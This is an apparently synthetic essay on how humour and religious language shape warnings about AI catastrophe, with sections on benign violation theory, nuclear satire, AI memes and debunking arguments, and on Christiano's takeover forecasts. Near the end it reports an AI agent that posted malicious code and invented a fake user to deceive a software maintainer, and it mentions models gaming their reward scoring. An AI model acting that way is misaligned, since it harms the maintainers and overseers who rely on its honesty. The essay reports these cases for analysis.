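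In *The Five “A”s of Meaning Maintenance*, Proulx and Inzlicht proposed that the same systems in the brain and body may respond to all violations of meaning. Routledge and Vess (2012) replied in *More than meets the eye* that they appreciated the meaning maintenance model but found its broad assertions "a little overambitious" and not always consistent with the data.

The model also depends partly on the disputed research on death reminders. It explains why thinking about death makes people defend their beliefs, so it has less to explain if this effect is unreliable. Inzlicht declared the social psychology of death "officially dead" in July 2025. A week later, after his friend Steven Heine replied, Inzlicht (2025) conceded in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that he might have got carried away, at least in accusing Heine of motivated reasoning.

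Even if the 2010 results are sound, they show only that people affirmed whatever the researchers offered them, whether that was a national identity, a punishment or a liking for order. As in the experiments on death and control, nobody asked them to describe a technology. No published study seems to have found that absurdity makes people talk about machines as gods or demons. A direct test could present the same warning about AI as either a company report or a film plot. If the model is right, readers expecting a company report should describe the danger in more religious language, at least if they are religious.

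In the Biggles experiment, among students who thought they were reading a real adventure, those who laughed more set lower bonds (r = -0.34). With about 30 people in that group, the correlation is on the edge of statistical significance. Proulx and colleagues suggest that the students who laughed had made sense of the story by treating it as a joke, and ask whether gallows humour might make a real threat less disturbing in the same way.

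## What jokes about catastrophe do

In Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843), a fire breaks out backstage in a theatre, and the clown comes out to warn the audience. They think he is joking and applaud. He repeats the warning, and they applaud even more. The narrator expects the world to end the same way, "to general applause from wits who believe it's a joke".

*Søren Kierkegaards Skrifter* (2002), the scholarly Danish edition of Kierkegaard's works, traces the story to a real fire at a theatre in St Petersburg on 14 February 1836, where many people died because nobody heeded the clown's shouts of "Fire, fire!" Clowns are supposed to say ridiculous things, so his warning was easy to dismiss.

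People who worry about AI frequently joke about it, often in religious language. The jokes might help them and their listeners face the danger, or they might encourage everyone to treat it as entertainment.

### Wrong and harmless at once

Gallows humour is joking by people who are themselves in danger. The sociologist Antonin Obrdlik studied it among Czechs under Nazi occupation. In 1942 he defined it as "humor which arises in connection with a precarious or dangerous situation" (quoted in Yoshimura, Bilbrey and colleagues, *Sanity through Insanity*, 2024). Obrdlik thought the jokes kept up the Czechs' morale and unsettled the occupiers.

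Germans also told jokes about the Nazis, but historians are less sure what those jokes achieved. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, raises the question of whether these "whisper jokes" were acts of resistance. They may instead show that many people felt free to mock the regime as long as they did nothing else about it.

According to benign violation theory, people find something funny, even a catastrophe, when it seems wrong and harmless at the same time. *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care* (McGraw, Warren and colleagues, 2012) defines a "violation" as anything that threatens a person physically or psychologically, including a breach of social or logical rules. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack, and the laughter stops if the attacker gets too rough or gives up.

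Threats seem less serious when they are far away, long past, imaginary or somebody else's problem. Distance should therefore make a tragedy funnier by making it seem harmless, but make a small mishap less funny because there was hardly any threat to begin with. McGraw and colleagues asked 87 students whether being hit by a car would be funnier if it had happened yesterday or five years ago, and 99% chose five years ago, compared with only 18% for a stubbed toe.

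Social distance had a similar effect. In another study, 90 students read an online exchange in which a woman discovers that her text messages to a charity have cost her money. Students who read that she had lost $1,880 found it funnier if they imagined her as a stranger than as a friend (2.65 against 2.18 on a scale from 0 to 5). Those who read that she had lost $50 found it funnier if they imagined her as a friend (2.69 against 2.00).

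McGraw and colleagues acknowledged that critics might find these comparisons too transparent, so they disguised the next one as an exercise in judging website content. They told some students that the photographs were real and others that they were fake. Students found a picture of a finger through an eye funnier if they thought it was fake, but found a picture of a frozen beard funnier if they thought it was real.

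McGraw and other researchers then studied a real disaster, Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in October 2012. *The Rise and Fall of Humor* reports how people reacted to jokes about the storm over 100 days. Soon after the storm, the damage was too threatening to laugh at. The jokes became funnier as the threat faded, then less funny again once the damage no longer seemed threatening enough.

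A catastrophe caused by AI would be far worse than Hurricane Sandy, but it is imaginary so far, which makes it easier to joke about. Unlike Sandy, which gets more distant every day, it is getting closer if the predictions are right. If the theory holds, jokes about killer AI should have become less funny as AI improved, at least to people who take the danger seriously, but nobody seems to have tested this.

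The theory has more trouble explaining jokes by insiders. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years should find the subject too threatening to be funny, yet such people make many of the jokes. Perhaps they feel the danger less strongly than their estimates suggest they should. Alfano, Astola and Urbanowicz (2022) offer another explanation in *Having a Sense of Humor as a Virtue*, arguing that dark humour often makes light of a person's own distress rather than its cause. Their example is amputees who have "I'm with stumpy" and an arrow tattooed on their remaining leg. On this view, an AI researcher can laugh at being frightened and still consider the danger entirely serious.

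### Does joking help people cope?

Israelis shared many jokes during the first months of COVID-19. In *When the times get tough the toughs get funny* (2022), Mahat-Shamir and Kagan analysed 237 text-only Hebrew memes that they and their friends and relatives had received on WhatsApp and Facebook. In one, the death rate of quarantine with children was "100% of parents", and another was a question about when the Nazis were coming.

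Mahat-Shamir and Kagan used terror management theory to interpret the memes. They concluded that the memes reduced the fear of death by affirming shared values, making people feel part of a group and restoring a sense of control, but they did not measure anyone's anxiety. They also began with categories taken from the theory, so their analysis was unlikely to produce evidence against it.

The religious language in one of the memes might well be comforting. The meme expresses pity for the great-great-grandchildren who will have to spend two weeks a year in quarantine, eating canned food, to celebrate the miracle God performed for Israel. In the joke, the pandemic has become an old story with a happy ending, like the ones behind Passover and Hanukkah. In terms of benign violation theory, looking back from the future creates distance. Nobody can joke about extinction in quite this way, because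 there would be no descendants to look back on it.

In a survey of 625 Italian doctors and nurses in the summer of 2020, those who used humour to cope reported less stress (Canestrari, Bongelli and colleagues, 2021, *Coronavirus Disease Stress Among Italian Healthcare Workers*). The correlation was -0.33 on a general scale of coping humour. However, that scale includes statements such as "I often lose my sense of humor when I am having problems", which a badly stressed nurse is likely to agree with whether or not joking reduces stress. Two questions about joking in the pandemic itself gave a correlation of only -0.09. The study also surveyed volunteers only once, so low stress may have made joking easier.

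Yoshimura and colleagues found no benefit from dark humour among 93 US veterans and serving personnel, whom they recruited through social media in 2022. Because no established measure of dark humour exists, their questionnaire covered aggressive and self-mocking humour rather than jokes about death or danger. Those who used more of this humour felt no closer to other veterans, civilian friends or their families. Those who made more jokes at their own expense were less satisfied with life, rating it 0.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 for each extra point on a seven-point scale of such humour. The unhappiness may have come before the jokes.

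The subject of people's jokes may matter more than how often they joke. Yoshimura and colleagues describe a study of child exploitation investigators in which those who joked about victims were more stressed and drank more, while joking about offenders was not linked to stress.

Even if joking relieves stress, it may not make anyone safer. A nurse who laughs in the break room still goes back to treating patients, so the relief does no harm. But a person who stops worrying about AI after hearing a joke may also stop doing anything about it. Laughter may make a disturbing experience less upsetting, as it seemed to in the Monty Python experiment, but whether that is good depends on whether being upset was useful.

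But some people joke about catastrophe and also act. Alfano and colleagues quote Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, a former comedian, who called a sense of humour "a powerful weapon" while leading his country in a war.

### Comedy and concern about climate change

The most direct tests of how comedy affects concern have been about climate change. In *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informational video about the climate, or a control video. The frightening and funny videos both made viewers more willing to take part in climate activism than the control did, but only the frightening one directly made the risk seem greater.

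The same team repeated the experiment with the same videos and a plan registered in advance. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, could not reproduce any of these main effects, though the funny video again raised perceived risk among the youngest viewers, aged 18 to 21. They suggest that replication is difficult partly because public discussion of climate change shifts so quickly. This difficulty would be even greater for studies about AI.

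In *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022) describe another preregistered experiment, which compared comedy with awe in a national sample of US adults. Parody strengthened belief in climate change and made the risk seem greater, but awe improved every outcome they measured, including support for low-carbon policies. In the 2018 study, comedy had affected intentions but not perceived risk, so the two results for comedy conflict.

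These experiments give little evidence that comedy moves people to act, but they don't support Kierkegaard's fear either, since none found that comedy made people less concerned. Part of the reason for the weak results may be that scientists' jokes are not very funny. *Engaging the dismissive* (2023) compared several kinds of humorous message about global warming and found no significant difference in how much they amused people.

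Researchers have studied jokes about AI less. In *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, Yeo, Su and colleagues showed people funny images about AI, global warming or microbiomes (communities of microbes, such as those in the human gut). For AI, some types of joke amused people more than others, and the effect on their willingness to engage with the post on social media depended on how much they generally enjoy humour. People also share jokes about things that don't worry them, so engagement is weak evidence of concern.

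Comedy can also undermine a warning. According to a 2025 analysis, the right-wing satirical website the Babylon Bee spreads climate denial through humour. The analysis takes its title from the headline "All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled", which mocks scientists for claiming certainty. Andreessen's essay on the AI "apocalypse cult" mocks believers in much the same way, and a reader who has laughed at them may not go on to examine their arguments.

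### Jokes about the bomb

Fermi offered bets on the end of the world before the first atomic explosion. By the late 1950s comedians were performing similar jokes for the public. Tom Lehrer's song "We Will All Go Together When We Go" (1959) consoles listeners that a nuclear war will leave nobody to grieve. Lehrer, a mathematician, introduced it as a "survival hymn", a play on "revival hymn". The lyrics advise people to "sing out a Te Deum" (a Latin hymn of praise) when they see the missile. The song applies the cheerfulness of a religious service, where believers expect to meet again, to an event that offers no such reunion.

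The most famous nuclear satire is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* (1964). A deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president then learns that the Soviets have built a doomsday machine, which will automatically destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks them. They have kept it secret because their premier was saving the announcement for a special occasion. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. The audience learns a principle of nuclear strategy from the joke, which is that a threat cannot deter people who haven't heard of it.

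The film has a religious joke too. When most of the bombers turn back, a general leads the war room in a prayer of thanks for deliverance from the Angel of Death. Then the president learns that one plane is still on its way.

Stanley Kubrick set out to adapt a serious thriller but made a comedy, Dr. Strangelove. He later explained that he kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh, until he realised that these were often the most truthful ones. The film opens with a notice that, according to the US Air Force, its safeguards made the unauthorised nuclear attack in the story impossible. But the journalist Eric Schlosser has described how President Eisenhower secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking the president first, so the comedy was in this respect more accurate than the Air Force's assurance.

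This shows that a joke can contain a true warning, but not that audiences took it as one. Nobody ran an experiment to find out, and laughter in the cinema is hard to interpret. In *Laughter without Humor*, a study of post-war literature and film, McDonald (2015) describes "atomic laughter", a "shattering shriek" that people give when they imagine the death of the whole planet. If McDonald is right that such laughter has no humour in it, someone may laugh at the end of the world without thinking it at all harmless.

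### Jokes about AI

The best-known picture of a language model is a monster with many tentacles and a small smiley-face mask. A Twitter user called Tetraspace drew it in December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The monster is a shoggoth, from H. P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness*. In the story, an ancient race bred these shapeless creatures as slaves, and the creatures eventually rebelled.

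The joke is about how companies train chatbots. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, written by all sorts of people and by spambots. The company then uses people's ratings of its answers to train it to be polite and helpful. The tentacles represent whatever the first stage produced, and the mask represents the second. Tetraspace told the New York Times that the point was that the model's nature might be completely alien to us, not that it is evil. Someone who doesn't know this could easily see only a demon in disguise. The drawing also implies that the later training changes only the surface, and a reader who finds it funny may accept this technical claim without noticing that it needs evidence.

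The paperclip maximiser began as a serious thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is funny because making paperclips is such a trivial cause for the end of the world, which people expect to involve a war or a god. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that an AI would not need a wicked one to be dangerous. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the idea into *Universal Paperclips*, an online game in which the player is the AI. Players start by clicking a button to make one paperclip and can end by converting the whole universe into paperclips. Many keep going for hours because they want to see the number rise. An employee of Anthropic later sent OpenAI's offices thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo. The prank was a serious accusation against a competitor, but both companies could treat it as office fun.

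"P(doom)" is a joke in mathematical notation. Statisticians write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and here the event is that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably terrible. The humour comes from combining a formula with a religious word. "Doom" meant "judgement" in Old English, and doomsday was the day of the Last Judgement. People in the AI industry ask for each other's p(doom) at parties, as small talk. People who would feel foolish making a speech about extinction can answer with a number. But the number is often less informative than it looks, because people rarely agree on what counts as doom or by when.

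The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* models its title on that of *Dr. Strangelove*. Kubrick's title parodies inspirational stories of personal change by having the narrator overcome a sensible fear. An "apocaloptimist" believes that AI might cause a catastrophe but is hopeful anyway. Because the word is silly, nobody has to defend it as a philosophy, which may help a film-maker who wants to talk to people on both sides.

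Scott Aaronson's pun "Mathocalypse" fits benign violation theory better than any of the other jokes. OpenAI's flood of mathematical results was a real loss to people who had worked on the same problems, but it didn't kill anybody. The pun also works in both senses of "apocalypse", because a world had ended for some mathematicians and the proofs revealed truths that had been hidden, in some cases for decades.

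### Joking in religious words

Most of these jokes do not depend on religion, but some do. According to the Atlantic, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party. At a meeting of the company's leaders, he set fire to a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. The chant could have been a party game and the burning team-building theatre, or both could have expressed exactly what Sutskever believed about the importance of the work. The people present probably did not all take them the same way, and nobody had to say whether they were joking or serious.

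A religious joke is an especially good way to voice a fear without committing to it. Someone who says "I think this machine may soon have power over whether we live or die" has made a claim and can expect questions. Someone who is polite to a chatbot so that it "will spare me", like one of the Reddit users in the study of "GPTheology", expresses a similar thought as a joke about appeasing a god. The conversation can turn serious if listeners are sympathetic. If they roll their eyes, the speaker can pass it off as a joke, because they will assume that no sensible modern person would say such a thing seriously. An engineering joke offers less protection because engineers do say such things seriously.

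Joking lets people raise a subject that most find embarrassing. It can also help them find others who share the worry. Yoshimura and colleagues describe crime scene investigators who use dark humour partly to find out who belongs among them, knowing that outsiders will find it offensive. A remark about summoning demons could do the same in a software company, where a colleague who gets the joke has probably read the same arguments.

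When people joke about catastrophe, outsiders cannot tell what is belief and what is play. This problem is common online, where it is known as Poe's law. During an argument about creationism on a Christian forum in 2005, Nathan Poe observed that without a winking smiley or some other obvious sign, somebody will always mistake a parody of a creationist for the real thing. People can just as easily mistake a sincere statement for a joke. After Elon Musk compared AI to a demon, he joked about the man in the stories with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon. Musk seems to have meant the warning, but the researchers who laughed at such talk were like Kierkegaard's audience, watching someone deliver a warning in the style of a performance.

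Jokes can also keep people from noticing what they believe. People who mention extinction only ironically never have to decide how likely they think it is or what they would do differently if they meant it, and friends who share the joke have no reason to ask them.

One way to find out what a joker believes is to ask them to restate the joke in plain words. Aaronson's pun passes this test easily, because the post then describes the results and how they affected the people involved. P(doom) passes if the speaker can name the event and the date. The burning effigy is harder to restate, and Sutskever might have explained it differently on different days. But the test only works in conversation, and most people see such jokes in a screenshot or a news story, where they can't question the speaker. A reporter who wants to show that the AI industry has become a cult will also find the chant more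 useful than the explanation.

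## Does sounding religious make a warning less credible?

Someone who reads that OpenAI employees chanted "Feel the AGI!" at a party may decide that warnings about AI deserve no more attention than a cult's. Just Tech's essay made a similar case more politely, arguing that the warnings matter less for policy because they resemble older prophecies. Such critics can point to the reasons people believe in an apocalypse, or to how often such predictions have failed.

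### Where the belief comes from

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. The belief that AI may soon destroy humanity has the form of an apocalypse.
2. People hold apocalyptic beliefs because of needs that have nothing to do with truth, such as comfort or a sense of purpose.
3. Therefore, people who believe that AI may soon destroy humanity are not justified in believing it.

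The usual objection to dismissing a warning because of its religious origins is that this confuses the cause of a belief with the reasons for it, a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease explains why Marx wrote about alienation, anyone who rejects his theory still has to find a fault in his reasons. Similarly, someone might take up AI safety to replace a lost religion and still be right about AI.

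The origin of a belief matters in some cases. If a person decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief is unjustified because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were. Kahane gives the more lifelike example of a doting mother who admires everything her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much. The question about people who fear AI is therefore whether they would hold their belief even if it were false.

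Finding an irrelevant influence on a belief isn't enough to discredit it, because every belief has a few. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have studied physics, but that casts no doubt on relativity. Kahane argues that an influence discredits a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that would track the truth. The experiments on fear, awe and absurdity are far from showing this about AI, because they did not link these states to religious words, let alone to a belief that a machine will kill everyone.

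As Kahane points out, a debunking argument can show that someone has no good reason to believe a claim, but not that the claim is false. So even a successful one would not show that AI is safe. The same kind of argument can also be made against people who dismiss the danger. An investor in AI companies has a motive to believe that the danger is imaginary, and so does anyone who would rather not think about dying.

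People enjoy stories about the end of the world, so the philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, thinks they should probably discount such predictions a little. But he proposes checking how good the believers' evidence is and whether they act on their beliefs. In a poll from May 2012, one in seven people worldwide said that the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by taking out large loans that they would never have to repay. Levy concludes that most were enjoying a story. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some act on their predictions by deciding not to have children.

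Levy thought it too soon to say which group the AI experts resemble. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests that he meant what he said. Others keep building AI while saying it may kill everyone, and their behaviour is harder to interpret. But behaviour is evidence only of sincerity. Some of the Millerites, who wrongly expected Christ to return to earth in the 1840s, reportedly gave up their businesses. Levy's question about the quality of the evidence matters more.

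### The record of failed predictions

A simpler argument is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. It treats past predictions as a reference class, a group of similar cases used to estimate how likely the next one is to come true. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists warnings from eminent people. Shortly after the Second World War, H. G. Wells said the end of "everything we call life" was close. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds warnings about radioactive fallout, overpopulation and pollution, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

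The answer depends on which past warnings are used for comparison. According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that one needless panic proves nothing, because other warnings came true, such as predictions of mass death from the Second World War and AIDS. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To show that a new warning is probably a false alarm, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done so. The coffee example is also weak, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise the French Revolution.

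A reader who compares warnings about AI to failed prophecies will expect nothing to happen. Geoffrey Hinton instead compares AI to other cases of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes his remark that nature offers few examples. His comparison gives a reader reason to expect trouble. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, since nobody has built a superintelligence before.

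The track record of extinction predictions is also biased, because nobody survives to record a correct one. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets, each with a prophet who predicts extinction, and suppose half of the prophets are right. All the survivors live on the other 500 planets, where every such prediction has failed. Survivors would see only failed predictions whether extinction was common or rare. Philosophers still disagree about whether long survival is some evidence of safety, but the record alone can't show that prophets of extinction are always wrong.

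This reply does not cover failed predictions of lesser disasters. Billions of people could have survived the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s in *The Population Bomb*, and many could have survived Morgenthau's war, so people would have been left to confirm that the warnings were right. These failures are therefore evidence that prominent experts sometimes predict catastrophes far too confidently. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, considers Ehrlich a close precedent for people who warn about AI. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to forecast collapse, supported similar fears with exponential curves, which AI forecasters also rely on.

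Some predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. Palladium, which is generally scornful of such warnings, notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts isn't proven wrong when people do act. This defense doesn't apply to Morgenthau, who said that nothing could be done.

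The usual list of failed predictions also includes too many from famous individuals. Levy points out that Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts. Most scientific papers from the 1970s on the future climate predicted warming, not the ice age that sceptics often say scientists predicted. The record is a good reason to start with a low probability when a well-known person announces a disaster, but the reasons behind the prediction still need examining. Palladium agrees that each prediction needs its own evaluation.

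### How much the wording should count

Suppose a listener starts with a 5% probability that a danger is real, then notices that the people warning about it talk about gods and doomsday. How far the estimate should move depends on how common such talk is when a danger is real and how common it is when there is no danger. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(danger | talk) = P(talk | danger) × P(danger) ÷ [P(talk | danger) × P(danger) + P(talk | no danger) × P(no danger)]

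If people use religious language in 90% of cases when the danger is real and 80% when it isn't, hearing it should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real only slightly, from 5% to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.76), or about 5.6%. If the figures are 30% and 60%, the estimate should fall to 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.57), or about 2.6%, roughly half the original 5%.

| Religious talk if the danger is real | Religious talk if there is no danger | Ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
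|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.6% |

The estimate depends only on the ratio between the rates of religious talk about real and imaginary dangers. Rates of 3% for real dangers and 6% for imaginary ones would also give 2.6%. The estimate would fall below 1% only if religious talk were more than five times as common about imaginary dangers as about real ones.

Nobody has measured whether religious language is more common in false warnings than in true ones. The witnesses at Trinity used it about a real danger and the Millerites used it about an imaginary one, but a few examples can't settle the question. Researchers could collect old warnings about such things as asbestos, overpopulation and the ozone layer, and ask people who don't know how each turned out to rate how religious it sounds. They would have to leave out predictions of human extinction, because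 nobody would be alive to study one that came true. They would also need the original documents rather than news reports, since reporters may have picked out the most dramatic phrases.

Religious wording matters most to a listener who can't judge the argument and has to decide how far to trust the speaker. Someone who understands the reasons for a warning can assess them directly and learns little more from the vocabulary. Strong evidence can also outweigh the wording. Suppose the listener whose estimate dropped to 2.6% then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real, and that is unrelated to how anyone talks. The estimate rises to about 21%. Without the religious talk it would have risen to about 34%, so the wording still lowers the estimate noticeably, but no longer enough to justify ignoring the warning.

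### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan challenges the first premise of the debunking argument, that a warning of extinction has the form of an apocalypse. In a religious apocalypse, the end of the world completes a moral order. God punishes the wicked and rewards the faithful, and history turns out to have made sense. Moynihan writes that extinction, by contrast, "heralds only the ending of sense". If humans go extinct, the universe carries on with nobody in it who cares about right and wrong.

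If AI kills everybody, not even the people who gave the warning are saved, so it is harder to see what comfort the belief could offer. But a belief can attract people without comforting them. Levy mentions the popularity of films about zombies and plagues, and some people may enjoy feeling that they alone have seen the end coming.

People often do hope that AI will bring completion. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes a debate in which Beth Singler compared the singularity to the Rapture, when, in some Christian teaching, God will lift chosen people up from the earth. In both stories, people are saved from their mortal bodies, whether by God or by technology. Singler also argued that people who talk about extinction by AI go on to imagine a new world rising from the ashes. That is true of those who want AI to sweep away existing institutions and build better ones, but not of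 those who think nobody will be left.

Moynihan sees another similarity to religion in the hope that humanity, with the help of AI, will fill the universe with conscious life. Believers once thought God had made the best possible world and had therefore already filled the cosmos with living things. Astronomers have found no sign of minds anywhere else, so some people now hope humanity will do what believers thought God had already done.

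The debunking argument is stronger against the hopes than against the fears, because people would want to believe in an end to death whether or not it was coming. Even so, the optimists may have good evidence for parts of their forecast, and their critics have to examine it.

Many people hold both the hope and the fear. Some who warn of extinction say it would be so bad because it would prevent trillions of happy lives among the stars. The hope partly determines how bad they think extinction would be, but not how likely they think it is. Someone who finds the hope absurd can still object to the death of everyone now alive.

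Moynihan thinks the religious echoes should make people check their thinking for distortions, not conclude that the risks are unreal. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, made a similar point in the debate with Singler. He said that nobody should dismiss warnings about AI as myths, and that politicians had failed to take them seriously for a decade. However, his examples were the use of AI in warfare, healthcare and education, which are good reasons to pay attention to AI but don't make extinction more likely.

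### Reasons in plain words

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped to invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He defined the danger in secular terms. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one who wanted to stop the US military. He considers the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

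A week later he gave his reasons at length in an interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Together with the lectures, they come to four main points:

- Companies are automating AI research, which could make progress much faster. Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.
- Training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring.
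- No current method for controlling a superintelligence has better than even odds of working.
- Security is weak. If a company paused for the sake of safety, somebody could steal its work and carry on.

Some of Christiano's claims can be checked. His example of bad behaviour came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The test shows that a model will sometimes deceive people to finish a job, but not that a model would try to take over the world or could succeed. The one in three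 figure is Christiano's judgement, not a measurement.

Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Someone who would believe in the danger regardless of the facts would not have needed those results. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. A critic could say that the evidence has changed only the date, as when a prophet recalculates after the world fails to end. Unlike such prophets, who postpone the end because nothing has happened, Christiano moved the danger closer because AI improved so quickly.

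He was not obviously speaking in OpenAI's interest either. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. He admitted that few people share this view, so it fails the test of broad expert agreement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, is more pessimistic than Christiano but states its case just as plainly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. It concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected result is human extinction. Readers who disagree can ask why the wrong goals are "very likely", and they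 would have to ask the same question if the essay used religious language.

### What accurate forecasts can confirm

For decades, sceptics could also point to AI's record of broken promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had disappointed even most of its researchers. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

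| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

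The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

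AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering. By August, it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong, including Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and five is a very small sample. Its results are also compatible with Todd's, because a few famous people can expect too much of AI while most forecasters expect too little.

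Recht doubts that the accurate forecasts deserve much credit. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid progress, draw on what engineers and executives say they plan to build, and companies then spend trillions of dollars building it. Recht calls these scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". This is a fair reason to be less impressed by the forecasters, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who fears the technology, because a plan that companies are carrying out on schedule is at least as worrying as a lucky guess. Recht calls the people who warn about AI a "millenarian death cult", but also thinks that what the technologists want should scare us.

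Accurate forecasts of AI's abilities do not confirm forecasts of catastrophe. A simple estimate of the risk multiplies three probabilities: that somebody builds a superintelligence, that people then lose control of it, and that the loss of control leads to catastrophe. Todd's results mainly concern the first. Suppose someone raises their estimate of that probability from 20% to 80% because of these results. If the other two multiply to 50%, the risk rises from 10% to 40%. If they multiply to 1%, it rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, and the person can reasonably remain calm.

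Christiano's figures show how much depends on the later steps. He thinks the chance of a takeover within a year at full speed is significantly more than 10%, and the chance of superintelligence is about one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must put the chance that superintelligence leads to one at well over 30%. An optimist could agree with him about the speed of progress but put that chance at 1%. Optimists such as Ray Kurzweil also predicted rapid progress, so its arrival supports them as much as the pessimists. New abilities also don't always have the consequences people expect. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth, and that most forecasters correctly predicted it wouldn't.

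The British politician Stanley Baldwin made the same kind of half-correct prediction. In 1932 he told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Bombers did destroy large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived. Palladium estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

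Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score than forecasts of test results. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will claim to have been 90% right. Survival would tell us little, because its probability is 90% if they are right and 99% if the true risk is 1%. A better test is to score their predictions of what will happen before any catastrophe, such as whether models deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano said in Toronto that the last few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something very bad. Christiano's remark would be stronger evidence if people who share his fears and people who don't had each listed those things in advance, with a probability for each.

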